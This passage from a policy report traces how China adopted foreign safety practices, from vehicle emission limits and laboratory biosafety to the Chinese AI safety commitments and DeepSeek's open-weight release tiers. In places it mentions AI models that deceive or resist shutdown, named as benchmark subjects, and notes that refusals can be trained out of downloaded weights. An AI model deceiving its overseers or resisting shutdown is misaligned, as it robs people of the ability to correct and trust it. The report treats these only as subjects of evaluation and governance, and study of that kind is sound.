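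*Vehicle emission and atmospheric pollution in China* reports that China went from its first vehicle emission standard to its fifth, equivalent to Europe's fifth, in 18 years. China then began to write more of the rules itself, a change that *From Imitation to Innovation*, a study of the standards for light vehicles, dates to the sixth version, in 2016. The public wanted cleaner air, and officials wanted standards that served Chinese carmakers more than foreign ones. The responsible agency at first lacked the expertise to write such standards, so it drew on domestic companies and research institutes, and used China's importance as a market to get information from foreign regulators and suppliers.

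China kept borrowing after that. ICCT, a research group on clean transport, describes the sixth standard as a combination of European and American practice and new Chinese requirements, with on-road car tests. DieselNet, a technical reference site, still classes it as based on European rules, and adds that Beijing once proposed limits based on American ones but withdrew them in favour of European-based ones. After following the European system for years, China seems to have found it easier to keep adapting it than to switch.

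#### Good limits, bad tests

The emission limits were much easier to copy than to enforce. In China Daily's *Official: China's vehicle pollution picture grim*, a vehicle emissions official said in July 2018 that companies were still making and selling vehicles that broke the limits and that many testers falsified results. Inspectors had found that half the fuel stations in the region around Beijing sold substandard diesel. Cleaner engines need cleaner fuel, so a vehicle that met the standard at the factory could still pollute heavily on the road.

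Some of the fraud was crude. Caixin Global's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) described a documentary in which a truck carried a fake certificate of compliance with the national standard. An inspection company in Sichuan used image-editing software to turn 43 failed emission tests into passes, according to Yicai Global's *Several Chinese Local Gov'ts Punish Agencies for Vehicle Emissions Frauds*. In such cases, local regulators withdrew the inspectors' credentials and imposed fines of up to 300,000 yuan (about $42,000).

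Enforcement seems to have improved, at least for new cars. The US International Trade Administration cites a Chinese carmakers' association as saying that more than 95% of passenger vehicles sold meet the latest stage of the sixth standard. This industry figure leaves out older trucks, where much of the trouble lay. It is still consistent with a pattern in which the means of checking limits arrive years after the limits themselves.

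China adopted European vehicle emission limits in 2000 with the text almost intact, but dishonest tests and bad fuel took away part of the protection. Counting the adoption as a full success would therefore have overestimated its benefit. The benefit depends on fidelity, the share of a practice's protective effect that survives copying.

### Laboratory rules

In 1974, in an unusual act of self-restraint, geneticists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The following year they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety. *Biosafety as Political Discourse and Diplomatic Symbol*, a 2026 conference presentation based on Chinese and American archives, describes how Chinese geneticists encountered the debate in the 1970s, as they came out of the Cultural Revolution. Their political experiences made them more sceptical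 of its arguments than their Western colleagues were. Some American officials came to see biosafety guidelines as a symbol of China's entry into a world order aligned with the United States.

China's national rules, the *Safety Administration Regulation on Genetic Engineering*, took effect on 24 December 1993, 18 years after Asilomar. They sort work into safety classes and require institutions to write matching safety procedures. Their first stated aim is to promote biotechnology research, ahead of public health. The archives show that Chinese scientists knew of the foreign debate, but this does not show that China copied foreign practices, and many other influences could have shaped the regulation over those 18 years.

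The evidence of copying is much better for rules on laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Hu, Xiang and colleagues (2014), in *Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations*, report that China had no specific biosafety law before the 2002 outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. The health ministry issued a laboratory standard in December 2002 and the agriculture ministry followed in October 2003, but neither document set penalties. In April 2004 China issued a mandatory standard that largely followed the World Health Organization's laboratory manual.

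In 2005 Chinese agencies added rules for biological safety cabinets, the ventilated enclosures in which scientists handle germs. They modelled the rules on a 2002 American standard and a 2000 European one, so the delay was only three to five years. One of the Chinese rules takes a test from the European standard in which a spinning disc releases particles of potassium iodide inside the cabinet. The cabinet protects its user well if no more than one particle in 100,000 is found outside. The Chinese and European rules also allow the same range of reduced air speed, 0.25 to 0.5 metres per second, and such specific matches suggest copying.

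The Chinese agencies also added to the American standard a requirement for alarms that warn workers when a cabinet malfunctions, and they set some stricter limits, including on noise. Hu and colleagues, who worked for a Chinese government quarantine bureau, call the result one of the strictest testing standards in the world. A strict standard does not prove that laboratories followed it, but the additions show that a country can improve on a standard it copies.

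China probably wrote these rules when it did because of SARS, while foreign standards explain much of their content. Without those standards, China would very likely still have regulated its laboratories after the outbreak, though perhaps more slowly and less well. The United States influenced the content of the rules, but that influence probably accounts for little of their adoption.

### What helped the practices spread

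The cases differ in the conditions that might have helped:

| Case | Benefit to the adopter | Role of export markets | Technical contact | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon locks, Soviet Union | Control over its own commanders | None | Very little | Secret |
| Reactor regulation, China | Safer growth of nuclear power | Probably small | Extensive, over decades | National regulator |
| Emission limits, China | Cleaner air and newer technology | Disputed | Joint ventures with foreign carmakers | Weak for years, later better |
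| Laboratory rules, China | Less risk of another outbreak | None evident | Little needed for published standards | No penalties at first, then mandatory |

The only condition common to all four cases is that the adopter could see the benefit for itself. None of these governments acted mainly to please the country it learned from. Chinese officials could see smog and had lived through SARS, and Soviet leaders already knew that a disobedient commander was dangerous. An American who wants a practice to spread to China will therefore do better to show that it protects Chinese people or companies than to present it as a duty of responsible powers.

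Low cost helped too. According to Saikawa, the Chinese government adopted the European car emission limits only once it was sure they would not hurt the industry. Costs also affect compliance after a standard is adopted, because many of the people who have to follow it face large expenses that the officials who signed it do not. For example, a truck owner who fails an emissions test faces a repair bill, and an inspector can save the owner that money by faking a pass.

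Export markets may have mattered for cars, but the laboratory rules spread without them. Technical contact mattered most where the adopter had to build an institution or a complicated device, and much less where a published standard gave the numbers and the test. This fits Ding's distinction and suggests that a detailed public document can sometimes replace a delegation.

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed. They also make the spread of practices look easier than it is, because historians are more likely to write about a rule that China adopted than about the many foreign rules it ignored. The refusal to help China with weapon locks is on record only because someone had asked for that help.

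### How AI differs

AI changes faster than any of these technologies did. An eight-year delay was tolerable for exhaust limits because a catalytic converter still cleans exhaust eight years later. A test for dangerous capabilities may be out of date within months, because newer models can pass it easily or do harm in ways the test's designers never considered. Chinese developers would have to keep up with changes in American practice, since a one-time adoption, like that of the European car limits, would soon lose its value. Delays in AI do seem shorter. DeepSeek's first safety policy came a little over three years after Anthropic's.

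Private developers also write most of the rules in AI. In the nuclear cases, governments owned the weapons or licensed the reactors and could decide to share what they knew. Carmakers are private companies, but governments set the limits they had to meet. An American AI company that has learned how to test for biological risks may want to keep its methods from competitors, even if the US government wants them shared. But companies can publish what they like without negotiating a treaty, and a Chinese developer can copy it the same week.

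Ding's distinction helps to sort AI safety practices by how easily they transfer. A developer could copy incident reporting, staged release or the outline of a safety policy from a public description. Thorough tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are harder to transfer, because the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous, and skilled testers rely on experience that they can't easily write down. Methods for protecting model weights from theft are harder still to share with a rival, since a full account of the defences would help an attacker. RAND similarly warns that technical cooperation on safety could also advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects.

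Such exchanges can happen without good relations between governments. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped host the meeting.

The biggest difference between AI and the earlier cases may be that AI safety practices are harder to inspect. An inspector can put a probe in an exhaust pipe or count particles outside a cabinet, though Chinese inspectors still falsified many vehicle tests. Outsiders usually can't see which tests an AI developer ran before release, how hard the testers tried or whether managers ignored the results. Open weights help somewhat, because anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese model and test it for dangerous capabilities.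 These tests can expose a model that a careful developer would have held back, but only after its weights can no longer be recalled.

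## Did the Chinese commitments of December 2024 copy the Seoul pledges?

The Chinese commitments are very probably based on the Seoul pledges or a closely related text. They keep general promises about testing, transparency and research, most of which American companies had made first, but omit the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. It is much harder to show that American practice influenced the decision to issue commitments at all.

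### How the promises came about

The AI Industry Alliance was writing pledges years before the Seoul summit. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials drafted the recommendations and the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge that Singer links to later regulation.

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024 were American, and only one, Zhipu, was Chinese. The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, so some people in the industry probably knew about the pledges before they were published. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), Zhipu's chief executive drew attention to the pledges in June at a conference where the heads of three other Chinese start-ups also spoke about safety. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", which gave the alliance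 that issued the December commitments a domestic reason to act.

The China AI Industry Alliance published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December, two months before the next international summit, in Paris. The document lists 17 companies as the first to sign, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax, but not Moonshot. Several signatories, such as the mobile network China Mobile and the security company 360, are not mainly AI developers.

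Two signatories of the Chinese commitments later also joined the Seoul pledges. On 7 February 2025 the British government updated its list of signatories, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported four additions: MiniMax and 01.AI from China, and Nvidia and Magic from the United States. This brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. Ten days earlier, Singer had suggested that more Chinese companies might sign in time for the Paris summit. The two that did were start-ups. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu signed only the Chinese commitments.

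The Chinese commitments reappeared under CnAISDA's name at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the changes. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth no longer mentioned AI agents and robots, but it added a promise to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk situations. A new seventh covered international cooperation, including sharing good practice in assessing risks.

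A website run by CAICT and the alliance also listed five new signatories, which brought the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models, and Moonshot was still not on the list.

DeepSeek's absence in July is poor evidence that it had changed its mind, because there may not have been a second round of signing. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from one, but a reader replied under the article that the July document was only a plan for future work, which nobody had yet been asked to sign. The reader's account fits the document better, since it presents CnAISDA's members, not individual companies, as making the commitments. CAICT also said that it would next work with the companies that had signed, as 汪 (2025)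 reported for the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The July 2025 text seems to be the latest version, but some later accounts still give the original number of signatories. In February 2026, for example, China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, had highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the Seoul text, as the UK government published it, with the Chinese commitments of December 2024. The last column gives an earlier American source for each Seoul promise where a clear one exists. "White House" means the July 2023 promises, and "company policies" means the policies Anthropic and OpenAI published later that year.

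| Subject | Seoul pledges | Chinese commitments | Earlier American source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists, before a model's release or update | White House |
| Organisation | Roles, responsibilities and enough resources | A named leader and specialised teams | Too common to trace |
| Risk assessment | Across a model's life, including before deployment | Across development and deployment | Too common to trace |
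| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risks become intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", not defined | Company policies |
| Holding back a model | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | None | Company policies |
| Published policy | A safety framework, due by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no date | Company policies |
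| Information about models | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses | Capabilities, limitations, fields of use, potential risks | White House |
| Outside scrutiny | Rewards for finding flaws; an account of outsiders' role in assessing risks | Oversight by "all stakeholders", with no method | White House, for rewards |
| Training and user data | None | Defences against data poisoning, encryption, access controls | None |
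| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights | Attack simulations, monitoring and emergency response | White House, for weights |
| Open source | None | "Appropriate safety measures" | None |
| AI-generated content | Ways for users to recognise it | None | White House |
| Research | Priority for risks to society | Risks from agents and robots, with findings made public | White House |
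| Wider benefits | Help with "the world's greatest challenges" | Help with society's "most pressing challenges" | White House |

The Seoul text opens with a list taken largely from the White House promises, followed by eight numbered commitments on risk assessment, thresholds and accountability. The numbered commitments were the summit's main new contribution, but the Chinese text resembles the opening list much more. Its only counterparts to the numbered commitments are general clauses about teams, risk management and baselines.

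The two texts also differ in scope, as the Seoul pledges cover only frontier models and systems, while the Chinese commitments cover AI in general, with some extra attention to large models. This broader scope helps explain how a mobile network operator could sign the Chinese commitments.

### How strong is the evidence of copying?

Singer concluded that similar commitments and "sometimes identical language" gave good reasons to believe that the Seoul pledges had directly inspired the Chinese ones. Both texts are presented as industry self-regulation, and both include promises about red-teaming, transparency, safety research and using AI to address the world's problems. Singer also co-wrote the article by Elmgren and colleagues that describes the two as closely matched, so it is not a separate opinion.

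The Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul pledges less closely than Singer suggested. Singer described both sets of companies as promising red-teaming to identify severe threats. In the Chinese text, the aim is to improve "performance, safety, and reliability", and the priorities for large models are general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could fulfil that clause without checking whether its model helps people make weapons. Singer also found promises of transparency towards governments in both texts, but the Chinese text mentions only stakeholders and the public.

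Identical wording is weak evidence of copying, partly because the comparison is between two English texts. A translator who knew the international vocabulary could have made the Chinese commitments sound more like the Seoul pledges than they do in Chinese. CAICT published the July 2025 version in both languages, and the Chinese text describes self-discipline as the key to winning the trust of society, where the English has "the international community". The English version was evidently meant for foreign readers, who would have known the Seoul pledges.

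The order of the promises is better evidence, because translation does not affect it. Five subjects appear in the same order in the opening list from Seoul and in the Chinese text: red-teaming, security, public information about models, research, and help with society's great challenges. Five subjects can be arranged in 120 ways, so if every order were equally likely, the probability of a coincidental match would be less than 1%. But drafters tend to begin with testing and end with broad social goals, so a probability of about one in ten is more realistic.

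The last of the five subjects, a promise to solve the world's problems with AI, has no obvious place in a safety pledge. Two groups of drafters could each have added it to reassure governments that safety would not hold back progress, but a simpler explanation is that they worked from a shared template.

However, this evidence also fits two earlier texts. The White House promises cover the same five subjects in the same order. The code of conduct that the G7 countries issued for AI developers in October 2023 covers them too, though it puts public information before security. The drafters could have used one or more of these texts. The Seoul text is still the most likely source, because it was the most recent, a Chinese company had signed it and others had been asked to.

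If copying and independent drafting seemed equally likely at first, and independent drafters would produce this match one time in ten, the match raises the odds of copying to about ten to one. The great-challenges promise is slight further evidence of copying. The drafters therefore seem about 90% likely to have used the Seoul pledges or a related text.

### A Chinese habit of making pledges

The case that the commitments originated independently in China is stronger for their form than for their content. The alliance that organised them had organised a self-discipline pledge by 2020, so it did not need to learn how to do this from the British and South Korean governments.

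Chinese industry bodies have continued to produce such documents. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents handle personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists 31 companies among the first signatories. In November, CAICT led 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, in launching another pact on the development of agents.

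The November pact also shows how misleading dates can be. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and other American companies signed an agreement on frontier AI at the White House. Chinese readers could learn of it the next day from China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). The American companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards and monitoring, a team to keep these working, independent outside assessment, and supervision by an independent board committee.

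The Chinese pact shows little sign of copying the American pledge, although it followed five weeks later. Its eight measures, as listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), include connecting different companies' agents, speeding up the use of agents in industry and widening access to them. The list does not include outside assessment or a board committee.

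Parts of the December 2024 text clearly have domestic origins too. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the alliance and CAICT launched a set of safety tests for AI models. According to Concordia AI, these covered ethics, data security and content security. Since the alliance was already working on data security, the clause on encryption and data poisoning can be explained without foreign influence.

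The same tests make a purely domestic origin less likely for the rest. They dealt mostly with what a model may say, as did the assessment that Chinese regulators required before a public chatbot could launch. If the alliance had simply written down its members' existing duties, content would surely have had its own commitment. But no commitment is devoted to content, and the text does not mention the "core socialist values" that Chinese content rules protect. The drafters seem to have followed a foreign idea of what belongs in an AI safety pledge, or at least to have written for foreigners who held that idea.

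Some of the similarity could have a common cause, since developers in both countries were building similar models and anyone who builds a large model has reason to test it before release. CAICT was also studying the most serious risks independently, and in September 2024 it published a report that discussed the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control. But if shared worry about those dangers had produced the commitments, the commitments would probably have mentioned them.

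### How much of the copied text is American?

Most of the copied content began in the United States. The White House promises, made ten months before Seoul, already included all five subjects that the Seoul and Chinese texts share in the same order. In one small detail, the Chinese text is closer to the White House text than to the Seoul text. The American companies promised help with "society's greatest challenges", and the Chinese text also refers to society's challenges, while the Seoul text has "the world's". A translator's choice could easily account for that.

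The British and South Korean governments were still essential. They turned the White House promises into an international text, invited Chinese companies to sign it and set the timetable that led to Paris. A Chinese alliance could borrow from such a text more comfortably than from a White House one. American companies deserve credit for much of the wording, but they probably needed other governments' help to get it to China.

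The safety policies of individual American companies had much less influence on the Chinese commitments. The Seoul pledges included thresholds and limits on release from those policies, but the only similar part of the Chinese text is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese phrase means baselines that fit actual needs. Such a baseline could be a minimum standard for any product, and the signatories did not say what they would do if a model failed to meet it.

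The US probably influenced the wording of the commitments more than the decision to issue them. The alliance had made such pledges before, the Party had called for safety oversight, and the Paris summit was approaching. The government also wanted a place in international discussions, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the likely main reason for the government's support of CnAISDA.

Suppose there was a 70% chance that the alliance would have published some safety pledge by the end of 2025 even if American companies had never made one. Their example could then have raised that chance by at most 30 percentage points. The 70% is a guess, but American influence could be the main reason the commitments exist only if the true figure were much lower. American companies could have had more influence on a specific clause, such as the one on red-teaming before release.

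The case is evidence only about the spread of voluntary promises. American law had no part in this influence, because Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 nine months after the Chinese companies made their commitments.

### What the drafters left out

Under the Seoul pledges, a company should publish in advance the level of risk it considers intolerable. If its testers then find, for example, that a new model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus, the company must add safeguards, and it must not release the model if these don't bring the risk below that level. Outsiders can compare what the company does with what it published.

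Under the Chinese commitments, the testers might never look for this ability, because the text focuses testing on reliability in healthcare, finance and other ordinary uses. If they did find it, the company would have to follow its own procedures for reducing risks, but it could still release the model without breaking any specific promise. The signatories also set no deadline for carrying out their commitments, as Concordia AI pointed out. The text leaves out most of the protection that the Seoul pledges offered against the worst risks, whatever the signatories have done since.

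The Chinese commitments add a useful promise to take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases. The Seoul text has no clause on open-weight models, though Meta and the French company Mistral, which both released such models, had signed it. The addition matters more in China because so many of its leading models are open-weight. The promise would be more useful if the text gave at least one example of an appropriate measure.

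Singer gives an economic explanation for the missing red lines, or thresholds that a developer must not cross. The Chinese government wants AI to strengthen the economy, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic it wants to show that it will not overregulate. A promise to stop at a red line might have looked too restrictive. This is plausible, but Chinese officials did not object to red lines as such. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line. CnAISDA's founding document, published two months after the commitments, called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

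The objection was more likely to a company's promise to withhold a model. Such a promise can keep a developer from releasing a product, while a general red line doesn't constrain it until someone turns the line into a test. The 17 companies also had to agree on one text, and the mobile network operator among them had little reason to negotiate over biological weapons. Another possible reason is that Chinese regulators already decided whether a public chatbot could launch. They required access to the model beforehand, and both provincial and national authorities had to approve it. The alliance may therefore have seen little need for companies to promise to withhold models themselves, even though the approval process tested mainly for forbidden content and discrimination.

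Ignorance of the risks is the least likely explanation, because CAICT had written about weapons and loss of control three months before the commitments appeared. In July 2025, CAICT presented the revised commitments at a session where its head, Yu Xiaohui, publicly warned that AI could be misused to make weapons of mass destruction. The revision added a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields" but, as Concordia AI observed, did not define the frontier risks.

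## Where do the written safety policies of Chinese developers come from?

DeepSeek's systemic risk policy of 3 December 2026 appears to be the only detailed safety policy from a leading Chinese developer so far. Its definitions of risk almost certainly come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its provisions for an ethics committee closely follow a 2023 Chinese regulation. American companies influenced the policy mostly through their influence on the European code and the Shanghai framework.

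### The Shanghai framework

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) as a non-binding guide that any developer of general-purpose models could adapt. It divides risk management into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, comparing them with the thresholds, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

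The framework sets red lines, which mark risks that a developer should never accept, and yellow lines below them, which give early warning. If a model stays under the yellow line, the developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. If it falls between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. Seven months earlier, the Chinese commitments had left out the duty to suspend, which the framework restored only as advice.

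Much of this comes from abroad. The six stages follow ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, which has a Chinese equivalent. The American policies of 2023 and the Seoul pledges already included thresholds with consequences. The laboratory's researchers added their own idea, the "AI-45° Law", which is the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, following a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

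Some of the tests are foreign too. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, used benchmarks called Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance. The names match experiments that Anthropic and Palisade Research, a Californian nonprofit, published in 2025. American research had therefore very probably reached DeepSeek's evaluator, though this doesn't show whether DeepSeek's own staff had read it.

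Version 2.0 of the framework has five kinds of red line in four risk areas, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an account of DeepSeek's policy by the Chinese news site 观察者网. The areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Chemical and biological weapons probably have separate red lines, which would explain the fifth kind. Concordia AI also tests for them separately.

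Each red line depends on the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. A model that can write working malware, for example, is more dangerous if criminals can run it unmonitored on their own computers than if a few vetted companies use it through a supervised service. It could therefore be acceptable as a service but not as a download.

### Few companies have published a policy

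Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax promised to publish a safety policy when they signed the Seoul pledges, but neither appears to have done so. DeepSeek never signed the pledges but published a policy anyway. With so few companies, this proves little, but it suggests that signing the pledges is a poor predictor of whether a Chinese developer will write a policy.

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot do not appear to have published comparable policies either. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of releasing weights. These measures could make the models safer, but they address only one risk. In a policy, the companies would also explain to outsiders how they will test the measures and what they will do if the measures fail.

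Three large Chinese developers have responded to the dangers of open weights within a short time. They may have copied one another, but a common cause is at least as likely, since their models were becoming better at cyberattacks and the government had called for more caution. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open source and "ensure security and controllability". Some observers overlooked the second part. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government recognises a tension between security and development but insists on having both. A developer that wanted to keep releasing weights therefore had good reason to show that it could control the risks.

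### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on its website on the evening of 3 December. 观察者网 noticed that the company had taken it down by the next day. DeepSeek may have removed the summary to revise it or to withdraw it, and outsiders cannot be sure which rules apply until the company posts a version again. The published text still shows what DeepSeek's staff had drafted and where they found their ideas.

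The policy covers the same four risk areas as version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu explains that the second question matters because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to.

DeepSeek reviews a model separately as a hosted service and as a download. For the download review, testers switch off the filters on DeepSeek's servers and test the model again in all four areas. This is closer to what a downloader would get, but the model may still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, and someone with the weights can train those refusals away. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them for biological and cyber misuse to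 see how dangerous they could become. DeepSeek's test without filters could miss an ability that such training would bring out.

DeepSeek next compares the model with two reference groups. One contains the strongest models that anyone can download, while the other contains the world's leading models that users can reach only through a controlled interface, as 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

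| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment, including tests without filters |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference | Red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and committee approval |

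A model gets a separate tier in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. This is sensible, since a model that is mediocre at most tasks could still be unusually good at chemistry.

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a level it considers unacceptable under any circumstances. Its staff also estimate the severity and likelihood of each harm and explain their uncertainty. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, they must record both the marginal contribution, which is what the model adds to existing danger, and the cumulative contribution. The cumulative contribution is useful because ten releases could each add a small risk that looks harmless alone.

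The AI science and technology ethics committee approves L2 and L3 weights. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. However, the committee includes members from both the safety team and the product team, which wants products to ship.

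If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't release the model as it stands. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news service, reported. Each released model should come with a model card that names the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarises the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explains the decision to release it. But DeepSeek did not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, so outsiders could see its conclusion that a margin exists without being able to check how large it is.

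### A limit that moves with the competition

The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 70 on a test of cyberattack skills, while the best open-weight model scores 60 and the frontier reference scores 80. The new model is then L2, so DeepSeek must do a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval before releasing the weights.

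DeepSeek puts the model aside for a few months. Meanwhile, other companies release better ones, and the two references rise to 72 and 95. The candidate still scores 70 and can do exactly the same damage, but it is now L1 and needs only a routine assessment. A second candidate, with a score of 85, shows the effect on the stricter tier:

| | At first | A few months later |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 60 | 72 |
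| Frontier reference | 80 | 95 |
| Candidate that scores 70 | L2 | L1 |
| Candidate that scores 85 | L3 | L2 |

(DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and does not set numerical limits, so real cases would be less tidy.)

American releases can therefore loosen a Chinese limit. Most leading closed models are American, so a new one from OpenAI or Anthropic can move the second candidate from L3 to L2. The first candidate's move to L1 depends on the best open-weight model, which could as easily come from Moonshot or Zhipu as from an American company. DeepSeek can also raise that reference itself by releasing a strong model under the L2 rules and then measuring its next model against it.

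The same mechanism can also keep a Chinese limit strict. A model that an American company withholds isn't available through any interface, so it doesn't raise the frontier reference. If OpenAI had withheld the model that scored 95, the second candidate would have stayed in L3, even if nobody at DeepSeek had copied an American practice. This effect could be substantial, but it lasts only until another company releases a model as capable.

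A good argument for relative tiers is that if criminals can already download a better model, releasing a slightly worse one gives them little new, while researchers and small companies may still benefit from it. But the weaker model might be cheaper to run or easier to train for misuse. A relative rule also relies on the judgement of whoever released the reference model, who may have tested it badly or not at all.

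Red-line analysis is DeepSeek's main protection against this drift, because a red line doesn't move when a competitor releases a model. Suppose experts set the red line at 65 because they conclude that any freely available model scoring higher could help a small gang shut down a hospital's computers. While the first candidate is L2, the analysis should show that its score of 70 is too high, and DeepSeek should withhold the weights. Once the candidate is L1, the policy no longer requires that analysis, even though the red line is still at 65.

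DeepSeek could still refuse to release the model if the routine assessment found an unacceptable risk. It could close the gap more reliably by requiring a red-line analysis in every tier, at least for models that come near a red line. The usual objection is that withholding a model that scores 70 achieves little when the open-weight model scoring 72 has already crossed the line, but DeepSeek's staff would have to do the analysis to find out whether that is true in a particular case.

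The gap may matter right away. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in every dangerous area it tested. If DeepSeek had classified the model on those results, the model would have been L1 in every area, and the stricter conditions would not have applied.

### Comparison with American policies and the EU Code

The Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months drafting its *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the Commission published the Code in July 2025. Developers that sign this chapter commit to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework", the Code's name for a frontier safety policy.

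The table compares DeepSeek's policy with the Code, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (effective February 2026), and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025).

| | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical risks; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
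| How limits work | Comparison with other models, then red lines | Descriptions of dangerous capabilities | Descriptions of "High" and "Critical" capabilities | Risk tiers that each company defines, with a safety margin |
| Effect of other companies' models | Can lower a model's tier | Some safeguards depend on what the industry does | Can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions | Can reduce the work if a similar model is already known to be safe |
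| Who decides | Ethics committee, for L2 and L3 weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on a safety group's advice | The company, though the Commission enforces the Act |

DeepSeek's four areas match the Code's much better than they match OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The clearest match is harmful manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it from its main risks in 2025, and Anthropic doesn't list it among its own. Someone copying either company's current policy would probably have left it out. California's SB 53 is also an unlikely source, since its definition of catastrophic risk has no counterpart to manipulation. But Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American, added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025, so the category alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek drew on the Code.

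All four texts let other companies' models affect the rules, but in different ways. OpenAI may relax a requirement if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the release has changed the real level of risk, and must publicly announce that it is relaxing the requirement. Under the Code, a developer can do less work on a model that is similar to a "safe reference model", but only if the reference model's own risks are acceptable. DeepSeek's reference models need only be capable, so a competitor's reckless release could lower DeepSeek's tiers even though it would not qualify as a safe reference under the Code. The requirement that a reference model's risks be acceptable is the most important protection in the Code that DeepSeek's policy lacks.

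DeepSeek's policy is better than the American ones on open weights. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so it has little need for rules about releasing them. OpenAI has released some weights but has no separate set of tiers for them. DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models, and its policy is the most specific yet on which safety measures are appropriate for open-source releases, a question the Chinese commitments left open.

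American practice goes further on models that a company uses only internally. 观察者网 reported that OpenAI's November 2026 document covers models from research through internal use to public release. DeepSeek also promises to assess models during training, but its approvals and tiers apply only to the two ways of releasing a model to the public. Under those rules, a dangerous model that DeepSeek used only for its own research would never go to the committee.

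### Evidence from the wording

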